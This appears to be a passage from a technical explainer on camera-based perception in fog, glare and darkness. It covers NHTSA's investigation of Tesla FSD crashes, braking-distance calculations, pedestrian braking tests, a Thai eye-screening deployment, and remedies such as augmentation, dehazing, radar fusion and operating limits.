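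NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026) reports that, in the crashes the agency has reviewed, FSD did not detect common conditions that impaired the cameras' view, or gave no alert until immediately before the crash. Tesla's answers also revealed more crashes in similar conditions, and in each of these FSD had lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it. If NHTSA is right, vehicle detection failed together with the detection of degraded camera visibility, which is meant for moments when the cameras can miss a car.

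Tesla told NHTSA that its updated degradation detection might have affected three of the nine crashes if the cars had had it. NHTSA records no such claim about the other six, and affecting a crash doesn't necessarily mean preventing it. In its summary of the upgraded case, also titled *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), NHTSA extends its concerns to the updated version. At that point, the agency did not know when Tesla had released the update or which cars had it.

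All of this is still an allegation. NHTSA has not concluded that FSD has a safety defect.

### How early a warning has to come

A car travelling at speed $v$ needs a distance of

$$d = v\,t + \frac{v^2}{2a}$$

to stop, where $t$ is the time before braking starts and $a$ is the deceleration. The table solves this for the highest speed at which a car can stop within a given distance. It assumes a deceleration of 6 m/s², a delay of 2.5 seconds if the driver has to react to a warning, and half a second if the car brakes by itself.

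| Distance at which the system detects a stopped car | Highest safe speed if the driver has to brake | Highest safe speed if the car brakes itself |
|---|---|---|
| 25 m | 18 mph | 33 mph |
| 50 m | 31 mph | 48 mph |
| 100 m | 51 mph | 71 mph |
| 150 m | 67 mph | 88 mph |

At 67 mph, a driver needs a warning 150 m before an obstacle. In fog with a visibility of 100 m, only 0.3% of the light from a car 150 m away reaches the camera directly. A system that warns the driver only once it has trouble detecting a particular car will therefore warn too late. It has to respond to the fog itself, by alerting the driver well in advance or by slowing down.

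The delay of 2.5 seconds also assumes an attentive driver. Such a driver has no time to brake if the warning comes one second before impact, and someone who has been looking at a phone needs even longer to react. In 2024, Tesla changed the "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed its chime, which presumably makes it easier to miss for anyone not looking at the screen. NHTSA has asked Tesla why it made the change and whether it studied the effect on drivers.

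Some drivers may not be watching the road, and a silent alert would be useless to one who is asleep. In October 2026, a Tesla hit a parked police car among flares and emergency lights on a closed stretch of freeway in California. According to Digital Trends, the driver reportedly told investigators that he had been asleep with Full Self-Driving (FSD) on. Investigators had not confirmed that FSD was active or that the lights affected the cameras, so the crash isn't evidence of a visibility problem.

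In its letter of 2 July, *Information Request ID EA26002-01* (2026), NHTSA asks Tesla for the figures that such a calculation needs. Tesla has to state the greatest distance at which FSD detects an object, and the greatest at which it can classify one, in clear air, fog, smoke and glare. For conditions that vary in strength, NHTSA wants a physical description such as the visibility range or fog density. It also asks how much time passes between the appearance of the fog or glare, its detection by FSD, the alert and the handover to the driver.

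### Why nine crashes give no failure rate

The ratio of nine crashes to 3.2 million cars is a poor measure of how safe FSD is in fog, because the 3.2 million includes every car equipped with FSD, whether or not it ever drove into fog with FSD on. Calculating a failure rate would require the number of miles that FSD has driven in fog, glare and dust.

NHTSA has asked Tesla for its mileage in each driving mode for each month since July 2024. These figures will help, but NHTSA didn't ask for them to be broken down by visibility, and they start after the fatal crash.

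The count of crashes is probably incomplete too. Tesla told NHTSA that limitations in its data and labelling kept it from identifying all relevant crashes uniformly, and NHTSA believes this could have led to under-reporting. NHTSA opened a separate audit because Tesla had submitted numerous crash reports several months or more after the crashes (*Information Request ID AQ25002-01*, 2025). Outsiders can't easily check the reports either. Tesla had the narrative and the software version redacted as confidential in the reports on two fatal crashes, according to TechRadar's *Tesla telemetry reportedly reveals that Autopilot was active during two fatal crashes*.

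Tesla publishes overall crash rates. Teslarati's *Tesla plans big safety improvements for Full Self-Driving v15* (2026) gives 5.1 to 5.7 million miles per major collision with FSD engaged, compared with about 2.1 million for Teslas driven manually with active safety features and Tesla's estimate of 699,000 for the average US car. The comparison with manually driven Teslas is fairer because the cars are alike, but drivers may use FSD on easier roads and take over in bad weather. US Senator Markey cited a Reuters investigation in a June 2026 letter to NHTSA and wrote that Tesla appears to have used "misleading and incomplete safety statistics" (Office of Senator Markey, 2026).

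Even accurate averages could hide a high collision rate in fog. Suppose FSD drives 99% of its miles in good visibility, with one major collision per 6 million miles, and 1% in poor visibility, with one per 300,000 miles. Over 100 million miles, it would have 16.5 collisions in good visibility and 3.3 in poor visibility, or one per 5 million miles overall. That average would still be far better than US drivers' average, even though FSD crashed 20 times as often per mile in poor visibility as in good. These rates are invented, but Tesla's published averages don't rule them out.

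The crashes are still useful evidence of how the system can fail. If data from one car show that FSD drove into fog, missed the car ahead and gave no warning, then this failure is possible, though how common it is remains unknown.

### Tesla's case for cameras

Tesla's main technical measure against glare is a feature it calls "direct photon counting". In April 2025, the company said the feature eliminates the degradation in camera performance caused by glare. NHTSA has asked for a technical description, test results, and a list of the hardware and software versions that have it.

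The name suggests that FSD's neural network receives the sensor's raw values instead of a processed image. If so, the network would receive detail that the camera's brightness curve and 8-bit storage can lose, such as the difference between two dark surfaces in a tunnel. It still would not receive differences that the sensor did not record.

In the earlier glare example, the pedestrian pixel collected 200 photons and the background pixel 400. If low sun adds 12,000 to each and a pixel is full at 10,000, both fill up and record the same value. An exposure a quarter as long keeps them from filling up, but the difference between them is then 50 photons, slightly smaller than the photon noise of about 56. A nearby pedestrian covers many pixels and might still be detectable, so the feature could well help, but it's implausible that it eliminates the effect of the strongest glare.

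Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, also argues that adding other sensors would make the system less safe. According to *NHTSA查FSD低能见度事故，没雷达是罪魁祸首？* (试驾备忘录, 2026), an article labelled as AI-written on a Chinese finance site, he considers it more dangerous for the system to have to decide which sensor to use when they disagree than to rely on one kind of sensor. Tesla developed its own high-precision radar and fitted it to some cars, but dropped it, reportedly because adding radar made the combined signal noisier.

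This concern is reasonable when the cameras have a clear view and the radar falsely detects an obstacle. It applies much less to the crashes in which the cameras lost or never detected the vehicle ahead, because there was no correct camera reading for radar to contradict. Whether radar or lidar would have prevented those crashes depends on how well these sensors work in the same conditions.

Tesla's internal documents may contain evidence about the limits of camera-only systems. Tesla gave NHTSA one titled "Radar Saves Us", which NHTSA calls particularly relevant to Tesla's understanding of those limits. NHTSA has asked for the related emails, reports and test records. The title alone doesn't show what Tesla's engineers found.

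Public statements could also affect how closely drivers watch the road. NHTSA asks Tesla whether 15 such statements are accurate, including a Tesla post that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions" and a Musk post that it "can operate in all conditions". But Musk has written that small animals on dark roads are hard for the cameras to identify, according to *Teslas robottaxi under lupp*, a Swedish news article from Dagens PS.

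Tesla began releasing its newest software, FSD version 15, to a limited group of owners in November 2026. In the release notes in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), Tesla claims a 25-fold improvement in the rate of critical interventions and better speed control in bad weather. The notes don't cover degradation detection or include results for fog or glare. The speed change could matter in fog, because a slower car needs less distance to stop, but the notes don't give the size of the reduction.

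### Where the investigation stands

Tesla's answers to the July letter were due on 12 August 2026. NHTSA's *Memo Granting IR Response Extension Request for EA26002-01* (2026) extended the deadline to 23 September for eight of the 24 requests, including those on photon counting, "Radar Saves Us" and false alarms. The August deadline for the request on detection distances did not change.

The public may not see Tesla's answers to NHTSA, because the company can ask the agency to treat them as confidential business information. Tesla did so for an entire earlier response, according to NHTSA's *Notice of Confidential Response to Follow Up Email of 7/1/2025* (2025).

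The investigation still appears to be open. Digital Trends described it as ongoing in October 2026, as did 试驾备忘录 in December. Neither mentioned a recall or a finding of a defect in this case.

### Braking for pedestrians in the dark

NHTSA's letter in the Tesla investigation covers only conditions that a car can't overcome by itself. It leaves out darkness alone because headlights may overcome it. Track tests of automatic emergency braking, which stops the car if the driver fails to react, show how well headlights make up for darkness when the car has to brake for a pedestrian.

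The American Automobile Association tested early pedestrian braking systems in four saloon cars for *Automatic Emergency Braking with Pedestrian Detection* (2019) and found that the systems were ineffective at night.

The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, then found the same weakness in crash records. Its *Pedestrian crash avoidance systems cut crashes* reports that cars with pedestrian braking hit fewer pedestrians overall, but not in the dark. IIHS also tested a small group of cars on a track by day and at night. At night, performance generally fell enough to lower a car's rating from "superior" to "advanced" with high beams and to "basic" with low beams.

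The effect of the headlights makes physical sense because their light spreads out. A pedestrian twice as far away receives about a quarter as much light. If a pixel on a dark coat collects 100 photons at 20 m, it collects about 25 at 40 m, and its signal-to-noise ratio falls from 10 to 5. The pedestrian also covers only a quarter as many pixels. Low beams make this worse because they point downwards, which leaves a distant person's upper body in the dark.

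One car in the group used only radar, which doesn't depend on light. It performed about the same at night as by day, but was the worst of the group in daylight. The two best cars at night combined a camera with radar, though IIHS notes that the benefit of radar varied in this small sample.

In 2022, IIHS introduced a regular night-time test with a pedestrian dummy. IIHS's *Few vehicles excel in new nighttime test of pedestrian autobrake* (2022) reports that four of the first 23 vehicles earned the top rating, while more than half earned only a basic score or no credit. Only the Nissan Pathfinder avoided the dummy in both scenarios at every test speed, according to Automotive Fleet's *IIHS Evaluation* (2022).

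Cars have improved since then. To win either of IIHS's two safety awards in 2025, a model needed at least an "acceptable" rating for pedestrian braking, which by then included tests at night. IIHS (2025) lists the Tesla Cybertruck and Model 3 among the winners, so a camera-only car can meet this standard. But the tests assess emergency braking rather than FSD, and they take place in clear air without oncoming glare, so a good rating doesn't resolve NHTSA's questions about fog and low sun.

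### The US braking rule

NHTSA made night-time performance a legal requirement in 2024. Its rule, FMVSS 127, requires automatic emergency braking on all new passenger cars and light trucks by September 2029. The systems must detect pedestrians "in both daylight and darkness", as AftermarketNews' *NHTSA Issues New Standard for Automatic Emergency Braking* quotes the regulator. The darkness tests allow no more than 0.2 lux of ambient light, about as much as a full moon gives, and cover both low and high beams. The separate low-beam test is important because of the large drop IIHS measured.

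IIHS president David Harkey said his institute had asked for the darkness requirement after its own research (Carrier Management, 2024). He also called the long wait until 2029 unnecessary.

Carmakers asked NHTSA to reconsider parts of the automatic emergency braking rule. NHTSA corrected an error in one pedestrian test and clarified the warning signals but rejected the other requests (Federal Register, *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles*, 2024).

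A court challenge to the rule has been on hold since February 2025 while the government reviews the rule, according to *The Road Ahead for FMVSS 127*, an analysis by the US law firm Nelson Mullins. In March 2026, the Department of Transportation told the court that it was preparing a proposal to amend parts of the rule. The September 2029 deadline still stood then, but it may have changed since, because in November 2026 The BRAKE Report, a trade publication, referred to a delay of the rule.

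The rule tests whether a car brakes for a pedestrian in a dark but otherwise clear scene, so a car could pass and still fail to detect that dust or low sun has blinded its cameras.

### An eye-screening system in Thai clinics

Diabetic retinopathy is damage to the blood vessels at the back of the eye that can cause blindness if it isn't treated in time. In Thailand, nurses photograph patients' eyes and send the pictures to specialists, who can take weeks to reply. Google developed a neural network to assess the photographs within minutes. Beede, Baylor and colleagues observed its use in 11 clinics and reported their findings in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics* (2020).

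The system checked the quality of each photograph and did not assess any that fell below its standard. In the first six months, it rejected 393 of 1,838 photographs, or 21%. Lighting was one of the main reasons. Only two of the clinics had a screening room that the nurses could darken.

In this case, the lighting was often poor because the room was too bright. The camera photographs the back of the eye through the pupil, which narrows in bright light. A narrower pupil acts like a smaller aperture, so the picture comes out darker with the same camera and flash.

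The nurses had worked with such photographs before, and some were frustrated when the system rejected a slightly blurred or partly dark picture that they felt able to read themselves. They could try again, but each attempt took time while other patients waited. If the system still rejected the picture, the patient had to see a specialist elsewhere, which could mean a long trip and a day off work for someone with healthy eyes.

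The 21% includes images rejected for any reason, and the study did not measure how many of them the network would have assessed correctly, so we can't tell how much stricter the check was than it needed to be. The results describe the system as it was in 2018 and 2019, but they are strong evidence that a quality standard developed for good photographs can make a system much less useful in ordinary rooms.

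### Warning too late and refusing too often

A check that catches more bad images usually rejects more good ones too. Suppose a car drives for 10,000 minutes (about 167 hours) and visibility is dangerously poor for 50 of those minutes. The table compares two settings of one hypothetical check.

| Setting | Poor minutes detected | Poor minutes missed | False alarms in good visibility |
|---|---|---|---|
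| Sensitive (detects 95%, false alarm in 2% of good minutes) | 47 or 48 | 2 or 3 | 199 |
| Tolerant (detects 60%, false alarm in 0.2% of good minutes) | 30 | 20 | 20 |

The sensitive setting misses almost none of the dangerous minutes, but about four out of five of its alerts are false because poor visibility is rare. A driver who gets more than one false alert an hour may learn to ignore them all. The tolerant setting is less annoying but misses 40% of the dangerous minutes. This trade-off might explain why a carmaker would make an alert yellow and silent, although Tesla's reasons aren't public.

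In its letter, NHTSA requires Tesla to count the correct alarms, false alarms and misses for two versions of its visibility check, and to describe any trade-offs from changes that reduced false alarms and needless braking.

False alarms can also cause harm directly if they make the car brake. NHTSA investigated 695,000 Teslas for four years over complaints of unexpected braking, then closed the investigation in July 2026 because it had found little demonstrated hazard (Reuters, *U.S. closes 2022 probe into 695,000 Tesla vehicles over unexpected braking*, 2026). That finding applies only to the cases NHTSA examined, and stopping completely on a busy freeway is clearly dangerous. In the two fatal crashes that TechRadar describes, Teslas with driver assistance engaged had stopped on freeways before other vehicles hit them. It is not known why the cars stopped, and the drivers may have fallen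 ill or asleep.

How strict a check should be depends on what happens after the system refuses an image. In a clinic, the nurse knows at once that the system has refused, the patient is in no immediate danger, and someone can take another picture, so a strict check is fairly safe, though it creates extra work. In a car at 67 mph, the driver has a few seconds to react and may not know that anything is wrong. A missed warning is much more dangerous there, and frequent false warnings reduce the driver's attention, which the system relies on.

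This choice is harder than it needs to be when a system can only carry on normally or hand over completely. A car could instead slow down when visibility first drops and alert the driver only if it gets worse. The model's own confidence is a poor trigger for these steps, since small vision-language models stayed confident in fog that hid everything. The Thai project added an intermediate step, in which specialists would first review rejected photographs together with the patient's medical records, instead of the clinic automatically sending every such patient to a specialist.

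## What improves reliability, and at what cost?

A developer whose model fails in fog or at night can train it on harder images, clean up each image before the model receives it, add another kind of sensor, or restrict where and how fast the system operates. Training on real images of the difficult condition has produced the largest measured gains. But training can't recover detail that never reached the camera. When that detail is missing, only another sensor or a lower speed helps.

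### Training on distorted photographs

Foggy and blurred photographs are expensive to collect, so many developers distort the photographs they already have. Using one fixed distortion is risky. Hendrycks, Mu and colleagues (2019), in *AugMix*, cite earlier studies in which networks trained on one kind of blur failed on other kinds. Their method, AugMix, varies the distortions while keeping the object recognisable:

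1. Pick one to three simple edits at random, such as rotating the photograph or reducing its number of brightness levels, and apply them one after another.
2. Repeat this from the original photograph until there are three edited versions.
3. Average the three versions with random weights.
4. Mix the average with the original in a random proportion.

Suppose a pixel has a value of 100 in the original image and 140, 60 and 100 in the edited versions. With weights of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, the average of the edited versions is 108. A final mixture of 60% original and 40% average gives the pixel a value of about 103.

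Each training step uses the original and two of these mixtures. The network gets the usual penalty for a wrong answer on the original, plus a second penalty if its predictions for the three versions differ:

$$\mathrm{JS}=\frac{1}{3}\sum_{i=0}^{2}\mathrm{KL}[p_i\,\|\,M],\qquad M=\frac{p_0+p_1+p_2}{3}$$

Here $p_0$ is the set of probabilities the network gives for the original, $p_1$ and $p_2$ are those for the mixtures, and KL measures how far one set of probabilities is from another. If the network gives "fox" 90% on the original and 60% on both mixtures, and "dog" gets the rest, the penalty is about 0.05. The penalty is zero if all three sets of probabilities are identical.

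AugMix lowered the average error of four networks from 29.0% to 12.5% on small images with the 15 ImageNet-C corruptions. It uses no blur, noise, brightness or contrast edits, so the gain extended to distortions absent from training. The main drawback is extra computation, because the network processes three versions of each image instead of one.

DeepAugment, which Hendrycks and colleagues introduced in *The Many Faces of Robustness*, creates more unusual distortions. It takes a network that turns one image into another, such as one that enlarges photographs, and randomly changes some of its internal numbers, for instance by setting them to zero or reversing their sign. It also disturbs the signals between the network's layers. Photographs passed through the altered network come out distorted but still recognisable. The researchers did this with two networks, producing two distorted copies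 of the whole training set to use alongside the original.

Under real conditions, AugMix and DeepAugment together helped most on blurry photographs from Flickr, where they reduced ResNet-50's error by 7 points. On ImageNet-ES, they slightly lowered accuracy.

A comparison on a larger network, ResNeXt-101, suggests that they help more with some conditions than others. The table shows corruption error on ImageNet-C, where lower is better.

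| Training of ResNeXt-101 | All 15 corruptions | Defocus | Motion blur | Fog | Brightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet only | 66.7 | 65 | 66 | 60 | 50 |
| About a billion Instagram pictures first | 51.7 | 53 | 55 | 42 | 37 |
| DeepAugment and AugMix | 44.5 | 43 | 42 | 47 | 43 |

Distorted copies helped more than a billion extra pictures did against blur, but less against fog and brightness.

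Depth-aware augmentation uses more realistic distortions. Kar and colleagues trained networks with the focus, camera motion and lighting effects from 3DCC, but not its fog. The extra computing time is small once depth maps are available. Adding depth-based focus blur to 128 small images took 0.87 seconds, compared with 0.54 seconds for uniform blur.

All the measured gains are on computed images. On ordinary real photographs, the average error in estimating which way surfaces face rose from 23.7° to 24.7° after the depth-based training, though this difference may be due to chance because each photograph has few labels. Kar and colleagues also show real photographs and video on which the predictions look sharper, but they don't score them.

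### Training on real bad weather

In the ACDC tests, training on real images nearly doubled HRNet's score in fog and more than tripled it at night. No other remedy covered here showed a comparable gain under real conditions, though some of this gain may have come from learning what Swiss roads look like.

At 3.3 hours per image, labeling the 1,600 training images takes about 5,300 hours, or nearly three years for one person working full time.

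Bad weather is also hard to find. In *Seeing Through Fog Without Seeing Fog*, Bijelic, Gruber and colleagues (2019) cite an estimate that thick fog is present during 0.01% of typical driving in North America, or one hour in every 10,000. They sought out bad weather by driving 10,000 km through northern Europe in winter, but still collected only 1,000 labelled frames in dense fog, compared with 5,500 in clear weather.

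A developer therefore needs to know whether training in one kind of fog also helps in others. Panwar and colleagues tested this in *FogDrive* with a system that combines a camera and lidar. The table gives the system's mAP for vehicles within about 40 m. Visibilities use the 2% definition.

| Fog in training | Tested in light fog (217 m) | Moderate (130 m) | Dense (65 m) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Light only | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.76 |
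| Dense only | 0.85 | 0.83 | 0.78 |
| All three, small set | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| All three, large set | 0.91 | 0.86 | 0.72 |

Panwar and colleagues recommend training on a mix of fog densities whenever possible. The advice is sensible, but most of the differences in score are small, and each score comes from the stage of training that did best on that test. The more useful result is that training on one density carried over well to another. In dense fog, the system trained only on light fog scored within 2 points of the one trained on dense fog.

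Laugros and colleagues found that robustness carried over weakly between the groups of corruptions they compared, which gives much less reason to expect training on foggy images to help at night. A developer should therefore collect images for each condition the camera will face.

### Cleaning up the image first

Restoration software is designed to remove fog, blur or darkness from an image before the model receives it. This is attractive when the developer can't retrain the model, for example because another company supplies it.

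Many dehazers, which are programs that remove fog from images, estimate how thick the fog is and then reverse the Koschmieder equation. The dark channel prior, a method from 2009, assumes that nearly every small patch of a clear outdoor photograph contains something almost black in at least one colour. Suppose the darkest value in a foggy patch is 70 and the fog light is 100. The program attributes all 70 to fog, which implies a transmission of 30%, so it subtracts 70 from each pixel in the patch and divides the rest by 0.3. It can overestimate the fog in front of a white lorry, because a patch of white paint contains nothing dark.

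A restored picture may look much better to people without being easier for a model to recognise, because restoration amplifies noise along with detail. It can also leave odd textures that were not in the model's training data.

The usual quality scores, PSNR and SSIM, don't reveal these problems because they average over the whole picture, and a distant pedestrian covers very little of it. Suppose a restored image of 1,280 by 960 pixels has a typical error of 12 out of 255. If the program also erases a pedestrian 20 pixels tall and 8 wide, leaving those pixels off by 100, PSNR falls by only 0.04 dB.

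*FogDrive* shows how far the quality scores and detection can diverge. The table covers moderate fog. DehazeFormer is a neural network for removing fog from images, and the detector was trained on clear images.

| Image given to the detector | PSNR | SSIM | Detection (mAP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foggy image, unchanged | 12.9 dB | 0.712 | 0.459 |
| Dark channel prior | 12.9 dB | 0.639 | 0.557 |
| DehazeFormer, as published | 14.3 dB | 0.735 | 0.501 |
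| DehazeFormer, further trained on FogDrive | 25.5 dB | 0.860 | 0.559 |

Images dehazed with the dark channel prior scored lower on SSIM than the untreated foggy images, but the method helped the detector as much as the retrained DehazeFormer did. Panwar and colleagues suggest that the detector depends on outlines and contrast, which the dark channel prior exaggerates. At each fog density, the best dehazer recovered only about 40 to 50% of the detection score lost to fog. Training the detector on foggy images recovered far more.

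Dehazing results on real photographs are less encouraging. *Does Haze Removal Help CNN-based Image Classification?* (2018) tested real and synthetic haze and found that dehazing improved classification little and sometimes reduced it. *Curriculum Model Adaptation with Synthetic and Real Data* (2019) tested three dehazers on real foggy road images, using a segmentation model adapted to fog. Skipping dehazing gave the best result in all but one case.

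The review *Remote Sensing Image Dehazing* (2026) describes similar problems in drone photographs. Two dehazers that left haze or unstable textures lowered detection scores by 3 to 8 points. The choice of dehazer mattered much less once the detector was trained on dehazed images, so unfamiliar textures probably caused part of the drop.

Deblurring and brightening have also given mixed results. Deblurring helped Sayed and Brostow's detector on averaged video frames but not on photographs with real blur, and brightening helped only with the darkest images in *DarkQA*. Restoration is also limited to the light the camera has already captured, while a method such as Lens can sometimes collect more by choosing a better exposure.

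### Why radar works in fog and lidar struggles

Car radar sends out radio waves and measures their echoes, commonly at 77 GHz, a wavelength of about 3.9 mm. Panwar and colleagues report that fog droplets are roughly 1 to 40 µm in size, so even the largest is about a hundredth of that wavelength. Waves hardly scatter from objects so much smaller than their wavelength, and radar passes through fog with little loss.

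Lidar uses infrared light with a wavelength of 0.905 or 1.55 µm. A droplet 10 µm across is 6 to 11 times as large as that, so it scatters lidar strongly, much as it does visible light. The pulse also has to cross the fog twice, which leaves a fraction

$$e^{-2\beta z}$$

of the echo that would return in clear air. In FogDrive's dense fog, 17% of the light from a car 30 m away reaches a camera directly, but only 2.7% of the lidar echo survives.

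Droplets close to the sensor also reflect part of the pulse straight back. If this backscatter is stronger than the echo from a car farther away, the lidar records a point in empty air and misses the car. Bijelic and colleagues put lidar's range at no more than 25 m when visibility is below 50 m. They probably used the 5% definition of visibility; under the 2% definition, the 50 m threshold would be 65 m.

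Radar captures only coarse detail. The radar on one test car had an angular resolution of 1°, or 1.7 m at 100 m, so it may merge a pedestrian with a parked car beside them. Radar also can't read signs or detect the colour of a traffic light.

A gated camera reduces backscatter by timing its shutter. It sends out a flash of infrared laser light and opens the shutter only when light from the chosen distance is due back. Light returns from an object 60 m away after 0.4 microseconds, but from fog 10 m away after less than 0.07 microseconds, when the shutter is still closed. Fog still weakens the light from the object itself, and the picture has no colour.

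Bijelic and colleagues combined a colour camera, lidar, radar and a gated camera in one detector, trained it only on clear weather, and tested it in real fog, snow and rain. The network exchanges information between the sensors and weights each one's contribution by entropy, a measure of how varied the values in a region are. A region of even grey fog has low entropy, so it counts for less. On the difficult cases, the system beat earlier fusion methods by more than 8 points of average precision in every kind of weather. Entropy is an imperfect guide, though, because random noise also has high entropy.

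### When sensors disagree

Elon Musk defends Tesla's camera-only design by arguing that conflicting sensor readings make a car less safe. An invented example shows which part of this argument is right. Suppose that in fog a camera misses 40% of the cars ahead and raises a false alarm in 1% of empty scenes, while radar misses 10% and raises false alarms in 3%, and that their errors are independent.

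| Rule for braking | Cars missed | False alarms |
|---|---|---|
| Camera only | 40% | 1% |
| Radar only | 10% | 3% |
| Brake if either reports a car | 4% | 4% |
| Brake only if both report a car | 46% | 0.03% |

Adding radar can increase false alarms or missed cars, depending on the rule for combining the sensors' outputs. But a developer can choose that rule and give less weight to a sensor when it is performing badly.

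Park, Jeong and Yoon (2026), in *RAF*, tested such weighting on K-Radar, a dataset of real recordings that includes fog, rain and snow. They added a camera to L4DR, a 2025 system that combines lidar with a radar that also measures height. The table gives its average precision for saloon cars, viewed from above.

| System | Camera image clear | Partly blocked | Fully blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lidar and radar | 77.0 | 78.4 | 59.0 |
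| Camera added, all parts trained together | 81.5 | 77.5 | 55.6 |
| Camera added, weighted by reliability | 80.4 | 82.1 | 59.0 |

With simple fusion, the system performed worse with a blocked camera than with no camera. Musk's concern is therefore real, although the harmful sensor here was the camera. Weighting removed the harm and kept most of the camera's benefit when images were clear. With a second lidar and radar system, simple fusion lowered the score from 38.8 to 25.4 when the camera was fully blocked, and weighting raised it to 38.4.

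To train the weighting, Park and colleagues labelled recordings by how much weather blocked the camera's view. The network learned to match camera features with lidar and radar features at the same place when the view was clear, and to separate them when it was blocked. It then learned to predict from the camera image alone which regions are reliable. A region with a reliability of zero keeps 20% of its strength in the final calculation. The labels mattered, because a version that learned the weights only from detection errors scored lower overall than one with no weighting (76.4 compared with 78.6).

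The extra camera more than doubled the number of parameters and slowed the system from 5.4 to 4.2 frames a second. At 30 m/s, a car would travel about 7 m between frames instead of 5.6 m.

Lidar remained useful in K-Radar's foggy recordings, even though fog scatters some of its light back to the sensor. Adding lidar to a camera and radar system raised the score in fog from 66.3 to 87.1. But the three-sensor system scored only 71.1 in normal weather, so K-Radar's fog may be fairly thin or its foggy roads may be easier.

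FogDrive offers weaker evidence for radar. Adding radar to a camera and lidar system raised mAP by about 1 point at every fog density, with the smallest gain in dense fog. The simulated radar covered only the front and carried less information than a real one. The version with radar also seems to have had more training, which could explain part of the gain. The test can't show how well radar works in fog because the simulation left radar unaffected by it.

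### Setting an operating limit

If none of these remedies provides enough information, the system has to slow down or stop. Its operating limits should be in measurable units, such as metres of visibility, lux or pixels of blur, because datasets define "light fog" differently.

By the stopping-distance formula, a car travelling at 30 m/s (67 mph) that responds after 1 second and brakes at 6 m/s² needs

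$$30\times 1+\frac{30^2}{2\times 6}=30+75=105\text{ m}$$

to stop. Suppose its detector works only to 60 m. The car covers half of that distance before it starts braking, and hits the obstacle at 23 m/s (52 mph). To stop within 60 m, it can travel at no more than 21.5 m/s (48 mph). If a wet road halves its braking power, the limit falls to 16 m/s (36 mph). With a lidar that reaches only 25 m, it would be 12 m/s (28 mph) even on a dry road.

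The same calculation gives a speed limit for a given visibility. If tests show that a detector works as long as at least 10% of an object's light reaches the camera, its range is 0.59 times the visibility.

| Visibility (2%) | Detection range | Highest speed on a dry road |
|---|---|---|
| 200 m | 118 m | 32 m/s (72 mph) |
| 100 m | 59 m | 21 m/s (48 mph) |
| 50 m | 29 m | 14 m/s (31 mph) |
| 25 m | 15 m | 9 m/s (19 mph) |

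The 10% in this example is assumed. A real figure has to come from tests that thicken the fog until the detector fails. The tests should cover pedestrians in dark clothes as well as cars, and the figure should be based on the lowest result.

Physical tests also need many runs. If a detector finds a dummy pedestrian 20 times out of 20, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%. It takes about 300 runs without a miss to show with 95% confidence that the rate is below 1%.

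The car then has to detect early that visibility has fallen. Bijelic and colleagues found that extreme weather was local and changed very quickly, so a regional forecast isn't enough. Slowing from 30 to 21.5 m/s at a gentle 2 m/s² takes about 110 m, and a 1-second delay adds 30 m, so the car must recognise the fog about 140 m before it needs the lower speed. If a driver takes 10 seconds to regain control (an assumed figure), the car would travel 300 m at its original speed, so it should start slowing before it hands over.

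The reliability map from *RAF* could help detect degradation, since it needs only the camera image after training. In the published examples, it marks fully blocked images as unreliable throughout. But Park and colleagues use it only to weight the camera, and don't measure how often it would miss a problem or raise a false alarm. A car with radar could also compare the camera's detections with the radar's. If radar keeps finding cars at 80 m that the camera detects only at 40 m, the camera's range has probably shrunk, and the car can slow down to match.

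Operating limits make a system safer, but they don't improve its performance in fog, and they reduce how often people can use it. If the harbour camera from the first example shut down in fog, it couldn't be used for the 30% of its images taken in those conditions. On foggy mornings, the operator would need radar or a person on watch.
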